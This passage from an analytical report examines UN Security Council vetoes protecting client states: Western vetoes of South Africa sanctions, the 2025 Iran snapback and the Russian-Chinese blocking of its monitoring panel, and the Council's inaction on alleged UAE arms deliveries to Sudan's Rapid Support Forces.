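| 30 Apr 1981 | Namibia | Impose economic and political sanctions, with oil and arms embargoes | 9–3–3 |
| 30 Apr 1981 | Namibia | Cut all diplomatic, consular and trade relations | 9–3–3 |
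| 30 Apr 1981 | Namibia | Ban oil sales | 11–3–1 |
| 30 Apr 1981 | Namibia | Impose a detailed arms embargo | 12–3–0 |

At least seven of these ten vetoes blocked binding sanctions, whereas most American vetoes for Israel blocked condemnations or demands. The draft resolutions on Namibia would have put pressure on South Africa, which was occupying the territory.

A British minister told Parliament that the draft resolution to expel South Africa would have infringed the principle of universality, according to Hansard (1976), the official parliamentary record. The General Assembly could not expel South Africa without the Council's recommendation, but two weeks after the veto it barred the South African delegation from taking part in its session.

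### Trade, investment and the case against sanctions

The book value of British firms' direct investment in South Africa, excluding oil, banking and insurance, rose from £545 million in 1967 to £997 million in 1974 and about £1.4 billion in 1976, according to Hansard's *South Africa Investments*. Inflation explains much of the increase. South Africa's central bank estimated that all British investment there was worth about £1.75 billion at the end of 1971, according to Hansard (1976).

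Britain also traded heavily with South Africa. Hansard's *South Africa* records that British imports from the country rose from £401 million in 1973 to £880 million in 1977, while exports to it rose from £374 million to £581 million. Exports had peaked at £690 million in 1975. British firms' profits from their South African operations reached £87 million that year.

The three governments defended their vetoes by arguing that sanctions would fail or backfire, and rarely cited this money. In the 1960s opponents of sanctions mainly doubted that they could do much harm to South Africa's economy. By 1977 opponents mostly accepted that sanctions could, but expected them to make white South Africans more defiant. According to *The Apartheid Issue at the Security Council* (Stultz, 1989), Britain's delegate recalled the Boer War and warned that white South Africans might retreat into a "mental fortress".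 In 1985 the American ambassador, Vernon Walters, added that economic growth was undermining apartheid by giving black South Africans more power.

Britain also objected to treating trade as a sign of approval. Its ambassador, Ivor Richard, said in 1978 that by that test there would be a very long list of countries British exporters should not have dealt with, according to *The Comparative Importance to British Businessmen of Trade with SA*. He dismissed the alternative as "gesture politics".

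The prediction that sanctions would backfire was plausible, but its supporters offered little evidence. Stultz found almost no references in the Council's debates to research on how societies respond to sanctions. South Africa's government began negotiating with its opponents in 1990, while foreign sanctions were in force, which counts against the idea that pressure could only make it more resistant. But it also faced revolt at home and could no longer argue that it was holding back Soviet expansion, so the negotiations do not prove that sanctions worked.

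### From a voluntary embargo to a binding one

For years the Western powers had no need to veto drafts on apartheid. In August 1963 African states proposed a resolution that described South Africa as "seriously endangering" international peace. That wording could have allowed binding measures under Chapter VII, so the sponsors changed "endangering" to "disturbing", and the Council adopted only a voluntary arms embargo. A proposed boycott of South African goods failed for lack of votes. Stultz writes that sponsors kept using the weaker phrase until 1977 to win agreement or avoid vetoes.

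Study committees also delayed action. In 1964 the Council asked a committee of all its members to examine whether sanctions were feasible. France refused to take part. The committee met 38 times, and in February 1965 a majority concluded that South Africa "would not be readily susceptible to economic measures". The Council did not formally return to economic sanctions against apartheid for twelve years.

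Several events then made it harder for Western governments to protect South Africa. In 1976 police killed protesters in Soweto, a black township outside Johannesburg, and unrest spread across the country. Jimmy Carter became US president in January 1977 after promising to put human rights at the centre of foreign policy, but his officials disagreed about South Africa. *The Carter Administration and the Institution of the 1977 Mandatory Arms Embargo* (van Wyk and Grobler, 2006) recounts that the Defense Department and the CIA did not want to lose South Africa's help with intelligence. In March the African members of the Council submitted four draft resolutions but did not yet press for a vote.

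In August the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and American satellites confirmed it. On 12 September Steve Biko, a leader of the Black Consciousness movement, died after police beat him in custody. On 19 October the South African government banned 18 organisations and closed a leading black newspaper. Van Wyk and Grobler argue that Carter then had to do something practical to keep his credibility on human rights. On 27 October he announced that he would support a binding arms embargo.

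An arms embargo would change relatively little for the United States, which had officially observed a voluntary one since 1963. The African states wanted more, and on 31 October they insisted on a vote on their drafts. The Council unanimously adopted the first, which condemned the repression, and the three Western powers vetoed the others. The American ambassador, Andrew Young, argued that sanctions would work only if Western governments acted together, because otherwise an American-owned subsidiary abroad could sell what American law prohibited. He also complained that other states were writing rules that would cost only the West. Libya's representative answered that he would gladly vote for similar rules on oil exporters, including his own country, according to the UN Security Council's meeting record (1977).

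India, which held the presidency, suspended the meeting and circulated a compromise. Canada and West Germany then submitted a draft that Mauritius's ambassador considered a "hijacked and somewhat disfigured" version of the Indian text. In the talks that followed, the Western governments dropped their demand for a six-month time limit, which would have let any permanent member end the embargo by vetoing its renewal.

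The African states also compromised on *Security Council resolution 418 (1977)*, which the Council adopted unanimously on 4 November. It classed South Africa's acquisition of arms, but not apartheid itself, as a threat to peace. This gave the Council grounds for an arms embargo but no ready basis for banning trade or investment. The resolution also prohibited help with nuclear weapons but allowed civilian nuclear cooperation, and it required governments to review existing arms-manufacturing licences but not to cancel them outright.

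These were the first binding UN sanctions against a member state. South Africa had prepared for them by building its own arms industry, and its defence minister, P.W. Botha, had said in August that while the country had money "there will always be suppliers". The embargo made some weapons harder and more expensive to obtain, but by 1989 Stultz ranked South Africa among the world's most important arms exporters. The UN sanctions still did not cover loans, investment, oil or ordinary trade.

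### National sanctions in the 1980s

Governments could restrict their own dealings with South Africa without the Council. The European Community began in 1977 with a code of conduct for how companies treated their workers there, which *Sanctions against South Africa* describes as its first major step towards sanctions. The United States stopped all exports to the South African police and military, including spare parts for transport aircraft. In a December 1977 cable, the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) warned that the American embargo was becoming wider than the UN's.

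François Mitterrand, a Socialist, won the French presidency in May 1981, ten days after the last joint vetoes, and France then changed its position in the Council. In July 1985, when South Africa declared a state of emergency in parts of the country, France and Denmark proposed a resolution urging governments to take voluntary economic measures. Britain and the United States vetoed an amendment that threatened binding measures, then abstained on the main text, which passed as resolution 569.

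American policy changed under pressure from Congress. President Reagan imposed limited sanctions in September 1985 to head off a stricter law. Congress passed one anyway, overriding his veto on 2 October 1986. The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act banned new American loans and investment, prohibited some South African imports and ended the landing rights of South African Airways.

The Western powers had vetoed a ban on loans to South Africa in 1977, but they could not make banks keep lending. In mid-1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its loans to South African borrowers and other banks followed, which forced South Africa to suspend repayments on much of its foreign debt.

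In February 1987 five members of the Council proposed binding sanctions against South Africa, modelled on the new American law. The United States and Britain vetoed the draft. The American delegate, Herbert Okun, said that each country should choose its own measures, and that binding sanctions might be hard to lift. The second objection had some merit, because the Soviet Union could have vetoed lifting them. But an expiry date would have solved that problem, and the Western powers had themselves proposed one for the arms embargo in 1977.

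A year later the sponsors tried again with a draft based on measures the European Community had already adopted. Britain and the United States vetoed that draft too, in March 1988. It was the last of seven vetoes they cast together on South Africa and Namibia between 1985 and 1988. France abstained each time.

### How far commerce explains the protection

Vice-President Walter Mondale said in November 1977 that there was no international consensus for broader sanctions, although ten of the Council's 15 members had just voted for them and only Western governments had voted against them. He also denied that Western economic interests explained the American vetoes, and he was right that other motives mattered. The United States also wanted South Africa's help in settling the conflicts in Rhodesia and Namibia, and feared that the Soviet Union would gain from a wider war.

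Even so, commercial interests explain well which sanctions the three powers accepted and which they refused. They accepted a ban on weapons, which Washington said it had already stopped selling, and refused bans on investment, loans, oil and general trade, where more money was at stake. A patron protecting its commerce could give up that protection in parts, starting with the least valuable trade, while one that feared its client's collapse would have had less room to compromise.

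Commerce also protected South Africa less in American domestic politics than in the Council. American companies that profited there competed for influence with voters, churches and members of Congress who opposed apartheid, and by 1986 the companies had lost. But the United States kept using its veto even after it had banned its own firms from making new investments in South Africa. By then it was defending its freedom to set and lift its own sanctions more than its trade with the country. The Council never imposed general economic sanctions on South Africa. It lifted the arms embargo in May 1994, a month after the first election in which South Africans of all races could vote.

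## Iran: sanctions restored despite Russia and China, monitoring blocked by them

When Britain and the United States vetoed sanctions on South Africa in 1987, the American delegate warned that binding sanctions might be hard to lift. In 2015 the governments negotiating with Iran had the opposite worry, that if the Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, Russia or China could later veto their return. They therefore agreed on snapback, a rule that prevented either country from using its veto to block the sanctions' return. France, Germany and Britain used snapback to restore the sanctions in 2025, but over the next year Russia and China kept the Council from monitoring them.

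### The sanctions of 2006 to 2010

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, after inspectors found nuclear work that Iran had concealed for almost two decades. Russia and China voted for the referral, which they did not do in Syria's case five years later. In July the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, a process that produces fuel for power stations and, if continued far enough, material for bombs. Iran refused. On 23 December the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1737, which banned the supply of sensitive nuclear and missile equipment, froze the assets of listed people and companies, and created a sanctions committee, now known as the 1737 Committee.

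Three more rounds of sanctions followed. Resolution 1747 (2007) prohibited Iranian arms exports, and resolution 1803 (2008) lengthened the sanctions list. Resolution 1929 (2010) banned sales of most heavy weapons to Iran and set up a panel of experts with a one-year mandate.

Russia and China voted for all four resolutions, but first weakened them where their own interests were at stake. Russia was building Iran's first nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and resolution 1737 exempted equipment and fuel for reactors of that type. A binding travel ban in the European draft became a request for vigilance. China bought Iranian oil and invested in Iranian oilfields, and none of the resolutions restricted oil exports. The 2010 arms ban defined missiles in a way that excluded surface-to-air systems such as the S-300, which Russia had agreed to sell to Iran. Russia still suspended that sale a few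 months after the ban.

The sanctions still hurt Iran, partly because the United States and the European Union used them as the basis for much harsher measures of their own. Iran's patrons, Russia and China, accepted the sanctions in resolution 1929 in 2010, even though two elected members, Brazil and Turkey, voted against it.

### How snapback works

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), also included China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Council endorsed it unanimously in resolution 2231. Most of the old sanctions ended, but the resolution provided a way to restore them, as Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes:

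1. A participant in the deal that believes another is in "significant non-performance" takes its complaint to the deal's Joint Commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it.
2. If the complaint remains unresolved, the participant notifies the Security Council. This starts a 30-day clock.
3. Any Council member can submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If none has done so within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
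4. The Council votes on that draft, which needs nine votes in favour and no veto.
5. If the Council has not adopted the draft when the 30 days end, the old sanctions resolutions apply again without any further decision.

Under snapback, UN sanctions on Iran return unless the Security Council adopts a resolution to keep them lifted, so a veto restores sanctions instead of blocking them. Russia and China could vote for that resolution, but they could not overcome an American, British or French veto, and vetoing it themselves would also bring the sanctions back.

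Britain or France could therefore start the process and complete it alone. Germany could start it but had no veto, so it depended on others to defeat the draft. If nobody used the rule by 18 October 2025, it would expire and the Council would close the Iranian nuclear file. Any later sanctions would need an ordinary resolution. This end date probably made snapback easier for Russia and China to accept. Without snapback, Western governments would have had little reason to lift sanctions that they might never be able to restore.

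The United States first tried to use snapback in August 2020. President Trump had left the deal in May 2018, but his government argued that it could still trigger snapback because resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant. Most other Council members rejected that argument, and the Secretary-General took no steps to revive the sanctions machinery, so the attempt failed without any permanent member having to use its veto.

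### The thirty days of 2025

After the American withdrawal, Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits. The JCPOA allowed uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent, but Iran reached 60 per cent. Weapons need about 90 per cent. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, over Russian and Chinese opposition. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the agency.

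France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) warned they would trigger snapback by the end of August unless Iran returned to serious negotiations. That timing would let the process finish before the right to use snapback expired and before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October.

The E3 notified the Council on 28 August, citing Iran's stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. They offered to extend resolution 2231 temporarily if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 10 September the IAEA announced an agreement with Iran on resuming inspections, but the agreement had no deadlines, and the E3 could not have checked Iran's compliance before the 30 days ended.

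South Korea, which held the presidency, submitted the required draft on 8 September, and the Council voted on it on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Security Council Report had expected the United States to veto the draft if it won nine votes, but it won only four and failed without a veto.

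To help Iran, Russia and China had also drafted a resolution extending resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026. Russia's first version would have barred the Council from substantive discussion of the deal during the extension, which European and American diplomats thought would stop the E3 from using snapback. Russia and China removed that clause, but the draft still included no concessions from Iran, according to Security Council Report. It failed on 26 September, with all 15 members voting as they had a week earlier.

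Before the vote, China's delegate said the draft was meant to gain time for diplomacy and did not take sides. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records that Sierra Leone and Slovenia, neither of them a party to the dispute over the deal, wanted concrete conditions attached to any extension. Their objections weaken the claim that only Western hostility to Iran defeated the draft.

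The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York, when it was already 28 September in Europe. Six resolutions applied again. They prohibited Iran from enriching uranium at all, restricted its arms trade, finance and shipping, and restored the old list of sanctioned people and companies.

### Whether the trigger was lawful

China, Iran and Russia had rejected the E3's notification as "null and void" in a joint letter on 2 September. They argued that the E3 had lost the right to use snapback by siding with the United States after it left the deal and by keeping national sanctions on Iran. They also said the E3 had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure before going to the Council.

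Britain's representative replied that resolution 2231 required only that a participant give notice of what it believed was significant non-performance by another. France added that IAEA reports showed Iran exceeding every limit in the deal.

The resolution's wording favours the Europeans. It starts the countdown to restoring sanctions based on what the complaining participant "believes", and it only encourages the parties to settle disputes through the deal's procedures. But under the deal, a complaining state is expected to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust those procedures. The E3 had begun the dispute process in January 2020 and later suspended it, so the Russian objection had some basis, though after five years of failed diplomacy another 35 days would probably not have changed much.

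The complaint about European bad faith is weaker in law, because neither text says that a participant forfeits snapback by breaking its own promises. It is more persuasive politically. China pointed out that Iran reduced its compliance after the United States withdrew and reimposed sanctions, which deprived Iran of the trade it had been promised. But the United States did not trigger snapback in 2025, and its conduct in 2018 did not cancel the rights of the three governments that stayed in the deal.

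After 18 October 2025, Russia and China also argued that on that date resolution 2231 had expired, the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue, and no basis remained for sanctions or a committee. This follows only if snapback never took effect. If it did, the expiry ended the paragraphs that had suspended the sanctions, and the sanctions stayed in place.

No court has ruled on the dispute. UN officials acted as if the sanctions were back, which they had declined to do in 2020. Rosemary DiCarlo, the head of the UN's political department, proposed eight people for the revived panel of experts. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, had told the Council on 26 September that "there will be no snapback". Russia had no vote that could prevent it, but it did have a seat on the sanctions committee.

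### A committee that two members said did not exist

Because sanctions committees decide by consensus, Russia and China could deny that the 1737 Committee existed and still block its decisions.

By June 2026 the committee had not approved DiCarlo's eight candidates for the panel or an American proposal to update the sanctions list, apparently because of Russian and Chinese opposition, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). The panel still had no members, despite its mandate, and the committee had held no meetings.

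Resolution 1737 requires the committee to report to the Council every 90 days. In March the United States, as Council president, acted as committee chair and circulated a report on the first six months. China and Russia objected to the report. They also refused to approve the Council's programme for the month because it included a committee briefing, so the United States issued an informal "plan of work" instead, as Security Council Report describes. Colombia tried again in June, with the same result.

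The briefings went ahead without a report. Before each one, Russia and China disputed the agenda, and the Council approved it by 11 votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. In March the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the two governments opposed a working committee because they wanted to protect "their partner, Iran", according to Dawn. Nebenzya, the Russian ambassador, accused the United States and its allies of whipping up hysteria about Iranian plans for a bomb that the IAEA had never confirmed.

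The committee did handle requests for exemptions from the asset freeze. By June it had received 13 and allowed them all. Each time, Russia and China wrote that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions, but they evidently did not lodge the objections that would have stopped the exemptions. The requests are a small sign that some governments were applying the freeze, since they would otherwise have had no reason to ask.

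The same dispute delayed the choice of chairs for all the Council's committees for more than eight months of 2026. Western members could presumably have ended the deadlock by leaving the 1737 Committee out of the package, but doing so would have conceded the point on which Russia and China had lost two votes in September 2025.

### The veto of 17 September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, as Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The 2006 referral had led to sanctions within the year. This time the Council already had sanctions in force but could not use its sanctions committee to apply them.

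The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended it for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. In March and June, 11 votes had been enough to set the agenda.

The veto did less practical damage than Russia and China's earlier refusal to approve appointments to the expert panel, in a committee that publishes no votes. Because members had never agreed on the experts, the Council had already gone a year without a panel, as Nichols (2026) noted in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. The veto ended the possibility that Russia and China might later accept appointments, but it could not end the 1737 Committee itself, which has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*.

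China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that forcing through a controversial draft would damage its unity and obstruct diplomacy, according to China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026). In the General Assembly debate two weeks later, his deputy blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the deal and on two rounds of strikes on Iran during negotiations, Global Issues reported. Those are serious complaints against the United States, but they do not explain why investigators would have made talks harder, since they had no power to use force against Iran or add anyone to the sanctions list.

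Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, offered another explanation, saying that the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners and that Russia and China wanted to suppress reporting on their own conduct, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). The US government accuses Russia of repeatedly acquiring short-range ballistic missiles from Iran, in breach of resolution 1747, and of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of resolution 1929, according to VOA.

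The helicopter delivery would be a clear violation if it took place and snapback was valid. The missile charge depends on dates that the American statement does not give, because resolution 1747 was not in force between January 2016 and September 2025. A panel could have examined both claims. The American explanation is more plausible for Russia than for China, because Russia earlier vetoed the North Korea panel while that panel was investigating Russian purchases of munitions, and the accusations against China are vaguer.

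Locetta described the veto as part of a wider campaign against sanctions monitoring, saying that the appointment of experts on Yemen and the Central African Republic had also been delayed or refused. Independent experts in both countries could embarrass Russia or Iran, since past panels reported on Iranian weapons held by Yemen's Houthi movement and on abuses by Russian mercenaries in the Central African Republic. Her government is in dispute with Russia and China, and outsiders cannot easily test her claim because committees discuss appointments in private.

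After the vote, the United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel within the committee and focus on getting a chair appointed and the sanctions list updated, according to Anadolu Agency. Both steps need the consent of Russia and China. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reported that by 1 October the United States was also seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. The obvious model is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team for North Korea. No such body for Iran appears to have started work by early December 2026, so national governments and the IAEA do what monitoring there is.

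### Votes on the war of 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran struck back at Israel and at regional states that host American bases, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. In the first six weeks of the fighting, the Council voted on three draft resolutions about it. The table shows those votes and the vote on the panel, which took place while the war was at a stalemate.

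| Date | Text | For–against–abstaining | Result | Whom the result protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Mar | Resolution 2817: condemn Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan | 13–0–2 | Adopted | The states under attack, though only with words |
| Mar | Russian draft: halt the hostilities | 4–2–9 | Too few votes | The United States and Israel |
| 7 Apr | Bahraini draft: encourage states to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | 11–2–2 | Vetoed by Russia and China | Iran |
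| 17 Sept | American draft: renew the Iran panel | 11–2–2 | Vetoed by Russia and China | Iran and, on the American account, Russia and China |

Bahrain presented resolution 2817 on behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan, and 135 UN members co-sponsored it. It called Iran's attacks a breach of international law and a serious threat to international peace, and demanded that they stop. Russia and China complained that the resolution was unbalanced but abstained. They could condemn the war that Israel and the United States had started, but vetoing the resolution would have meant siding with Iran against the Gulf states, with which both have close ties. The resolution imposed no penalty, so letting it pass did Iran little harm.

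Only China, Pakistan, Russia and Somalia voted for the Russian draft. The United States and Latvia voted against it, and nine members abstained. American allies and several other governments would not support a Russian text, and their abstentions spared the United States the embarrassment of vetoing a draft about its own war.

The weakened Hormuz draft "strongly encourages" states that use the strait to coordinate defensive efforts (quoted in Tunik-Fryz, *Russia and China veto UN Security Council resolution*, 2026). Pakistan and Colombia abstained (Geo News, *China, Russia veto UN resolution on protecting Hormuz shipping*, 2026). The veto kept Iran's opponents from claiming the Council's support for naval escorts through Iran's blockade. But states can already defend their own ships without a resolution, so Iran's gain was mainly diplomatic.

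Lederer and Amiri reported that the vote also took place hours before President Trump's deadline for Iran to open the strait. Russia and China could reasonably fear that the United States would treat almost any resolution as approval for an attack. Their legal objection also served Iran's interest. The United States and Iran agreed on a two-week ceasefire on the day of the vote and later extended it, without the Council's help. The strait remained effectively closed in June, and in September Fu was urging the parties to restore the ceasefire.

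### What snapback secured

Snapback restored sanctions that Russia and China would otherwise have blocked, and they legally bind every UN member until the Council votes to lift them. Any Western permanent member can veto that vote, so Russia and China can no longer free Iran from them. The European Union reimposed its own sanctions within two days of the UN measures' return. Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, told the General Assembly on 1 October 2026 that the UN measures remained fully in force despite the vetoes, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026).

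The rule could not make Russia and China comply with the restored sanctions. Both are among Iran's most important partners in trade and arms, and they reject these sanctions outright, whereas they still formally accept those on North Korea. The rule also brought back the resolutions of 2006 to 2010 with their old gaps, so China can buy Iranian oil without violating any of them.

The return of sanctions did not bring back inspectors either. It probably gave Iran another reason to refuse access, although the strikes of June 2025 had disrupted inspections before the E3 acted. The IAEA's last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was 440.9 kilograms, and since the strikes the agency has been unable to establish where the stock is or how much of it remains.

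In September 2025 Behnam Ben Taleblu, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, told RFE/RL that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments recreated a panel of experts. By that test it has failed. The test is too strict, because sanctions without investigators still constrain banks and governments that want to obey the law, but the missing panel does reflect a design flaw. Resolution 2231 restored the sanctions automatically, while the chair, the experts, additions to the sanctions list and the panel's renewal still required Russian and Chinese consent. The negotiators could have closed much of this gap in 2015 by naming a standing group of experts in advance and keeping it in place until the Council voted to dismiss it. The drafters of an AI agreement could do the same.

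## The United Arab Emirates and the arms embargo on Darfur

The Security Council's panel of experts on Sudan has investigated the country's civil war since it broke out in April 2023. In January 2024 the panel wrote that accusations of arms deliveries from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to one side were credible. The UAE denies them. It is a close partner of the United States and hosts data centres for American AI companies. The Council has taken no measures against the UAE, and no draft resolution aimed at it is known to have reached a vote. If Britain or the United States protected the UAE, they did so through a hidden veto or by means that leave even less of a record.

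### The embargo and the Rapid Support Forces

In 2003 Sudan's government armed Arab militias, the Janjaweed, to put down a rebellion in the western region of Darfur. The Council banned arms supplies to non-government forces there in 2004. Resolution 1591 of March 2005 extended the ban to government forces in Darfur, added travel bans and asset freezes, and set up a sanctions committee and a panel of experts. The embargo covers only Darfur, so a state can lawfully sell weapons to the Sudanese army for use elsewhere in Sudan.

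The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) grew out of the Janjaweed. Their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, joined the army in overthrowing a civilian-led government in 2021, then went to war with the army. The fighting has killed at least 59,000 people and displaced about 13 million, according to *UN report details foreign networks fueling war in Sudan* (Mcneil, 2026). In October 2025 the RSF took El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur.

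### What the panel wrote

From June 2023, flight trackers recorded frequent cargo flights from Abu Dhabi to Am Djarass, a town in eastern Chad near the Darfur border. American newspapers and a Sudanese general said the planes carried weapons for the RSF. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2024) called these allegations "credible". The panel's sources in Chad and Darfur, including local leaders and members of armed groups, said that crews unloaded arms and ammunition several times a week. Small truck convoys then took the cargo to the border, where the RSF collected it.

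The panel added that transfers of arms into Darfur violated the embargo, but it did not state outright that the UAE had violated it. The experts could not enter Darfur, and their information about the planes' contents came mainly from what people told them.

In November 2024 the experts sent the sanctions committee a confidential 14-page report, which reached the Guardian. According to Middle East Eye, the report documented a "consistent pattern" of heavy cargo flights from the UAE into Chad. This pattern is evidence of an airlift but does not show what the planes carried.

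The panel was more cautious in its next public report, the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2025). It had studied activity at Am Djarass between May and October 2024 and was "unable to confirm" that military supplies had gone from there to Darfur. Chad had not answered its request to visit the border. Yet the panel also listed three RSF supply routes, all starting at Am Djarass airport. Its passage on external support to the RSF does not mention the UAE, so the panel neither repeated nor withdrew its judgement of the year before.

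The panel found reports of Colombian mercenaries in Darfur credible, and Colombia apologised to Sudan. In May, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Colombian contractors, apparently hired by a company in the UAE, had passed through Emirati military bases on their way to join the RSF. In July, *Boeings identified in Reuters report carried weapons for Sudanese paramilitary* (Lewis, Levinson and Dziadosz, 2026) described a new draft report by the panel. The draft found that Boeing 727s, which Reuters had linked to an American military contractor's companies, had carried mercenaries, weapons and drones for the RSF.

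A separate UN fact-finding mission, which answers to the Human Rights Council, reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe that people and companies "operating from, registered in, or linked to" the UAE had played a significant role in recruiting, paying and moving foreign fighters for the RSF. This wording does not blame the Emirati government, which might not control every company registered in Dubai. But if Human Rights Watch is right that foreign fighters passed through military bases, it is harder to see how they could have done so without the government's knowledge.

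### The Emirati reply

The UAE told the panel in December 2023 that it had no part in shipping arms to the RSF through Chad. It said that its planes carried humanitarian aid and that it had set up a field hospital at Am Djarass for Sudanese refugees.

The UAE's ambassador, Mohamed Abushahab, gave a fuller answer in the *Letter dated 29 April 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025). He wrote that the UAE "has not provided and is not providing support or supplies" to any party to the war, and that the panel's 2025 report contained no findings against it. He accused Sudan's representative of publicising confidential reports, quoting them out of context and misstating the final report before it came out. He added that the representative spoke for one of the warring parties, an army that had overthrown a civilian-led government. He said the UAE wanted an immediate ceasefire and held both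 sides responsible for atrocities, and that since the war began it had committed more than $600 million in aid and sent 162 relief flights with over 12,000 tons of supplies.

That many relief flights could account for much of the traffic the trackers saw, although aid and weapons can use the same airport. In a statement carried by Gulf Today (2025), the Emirati mission went further and said the panel had refuted Sudan's allegations. That overstates the report, which only failed to confirm them. Sudan disputed the Emirati reading in its own letter to the Council, which Security Council Report's *S/2025/277* (2025) summarises.

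The UAE also rejected the fact-finding mission's report and denied giving the RSF military, logistical, financial or political support. Chad told the mission that it was neutral and knew of no weapons crossing its territory, according to The Jerusalem Post. The UAE said it complied fully with UN sanctions and called for stronger ones (Ata, *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan*, 2026). It was still contesting UN findings in November (PassBlue, *UN Report of Emirates' Role in Sudanese War*, 2026).

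### Sudan's case at the International Court of Justice

In March 2025 Sudan sued the UAE at the International Court of Justice. It argued that the UAE had armed the RSF and was therefore complicit in genocide against the Masalit, a non-Arab people of West Darfur. Sudan also asked the court for emergency orders.

Article IX of the Genocide Convention lets one party sue another at the International Court of Justice. When the UAE joined the convention in 2005, it rejected that article in a reservation. On 5 May 2025 the court refused Sudan's request for emergency orders by 14 votes to two, because the reservation meant it manifestly lacked jurisdiction. It also voted nine to seven to remove the case from its list. The court did not examine whether the UAE had armed anyone, so the dismissal supports neither side's account of the facts. It did close a route to a binding judgment that no permanent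 member could have vetoed.

### What the Council and its committee did

The UAE held an elected seat on the Council until the end of 2023, which also gave it a seat on the Sudan committee. The committee decides by consensus, so the UAE could have blocked any listing during the first eight months of the war without a patron's help. It was still a member when the committee received the panel's report on 22 December.

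The committee discussed that report on 15 January 2024 and publicly reminded the parties in Darfur of their duty to protect civilians, according to the UN (2024). In April Sudan asked the Council for an urgent meeting on what it called Emirati aggression. The Council held a closed meeting on 29 April, but discussed the threat to El Fasher instead. Sudan made its accusation in open session in June, with Abushahab there to answer it.

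Britain drafted Resolution 2736, which the Council adopted that month by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining. The resolution demanded that the RSF end its siege of El Fasher. It also reminded states that facilitate arms transfers to Darfur of their duty to respect the embargo, but did not name any. In November 2024 Russia vetoed a draft by Britain and Sierra Leone that called for an end to the fighting. That draft did not accuse the UAE either. Russia said it objected because the draft slighted the Sudanese government's authority.

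The committee listed two RSF generals in November 2024 and four more people affiliated with the RSF in February 2026, according to Security Council Report's *March 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). None of the six was an Emirati official. The committee had no chair when it listed the four in February (UN Security Council, 2026), so the vacancy did not by itself prevent listings. It is not public whether any member ever proposed listing an Emirati.

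The committee has also taken longer to release the panel's findings. It considered the December 2023 report within four weeks but took more than three months to consider the next. A later report reached Council members on 13 July 2026 and was still unpublished in mid-October. Amjad Farid, an adviser to Sudan's ruling council, blamed Emirati pressure, according to allAfrica's *UK Call to Publish Darfur Experts' Report Raises Questions* (2026), but he is a party to the dispute and offered no evidence. The missing chairs are another possible cause, and the UAE itself complained about the delay in 2025.

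In 2026 the dispute shifted to the embargo's scope. The United States, which drafts the Council's texts on the Sudan sanctions, proposed extending the arms ban to the whole country and restricting drones and dual-use technology. Sudan objected. China and Russia wanted to keep the sanctions confined to Darfur, according to Massoud's *UN Security Council extends arms embargo in Sudan's Darfur* (2026). In September the Council adopted a one-month extension to gain time. Boechat's *UN extends Sudan sanctions to December* (2026) reports that the United States withdrew its proposal in October for lack of support, and that several members preferred a simple one-year renewal. Resolution 2830, adopted unanimously on 8 October, extended the sanctions until 11 December 2026 and the panel's mandate until 11 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council approves another technical rollover of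 Sudan sanctions* (2026).

Massoud (2026) reports in *UAE urges UN Security Council to expand Sudan arms embargo nationwide* that the UAE supported extending the embargo from Darfur to all of Sudan. This fits its claim to have nothing to hide, but it would also fit support for the RSF, because a nationwide ban would cut off the army's legal arms purchases, while arms for the RSF in Darfur are already illegal. The United States could therefore press for the ban without offending the UAE, so the proposal is weak evidence about whether the United States was protecting the UAE.

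### Evidence of British and American protection

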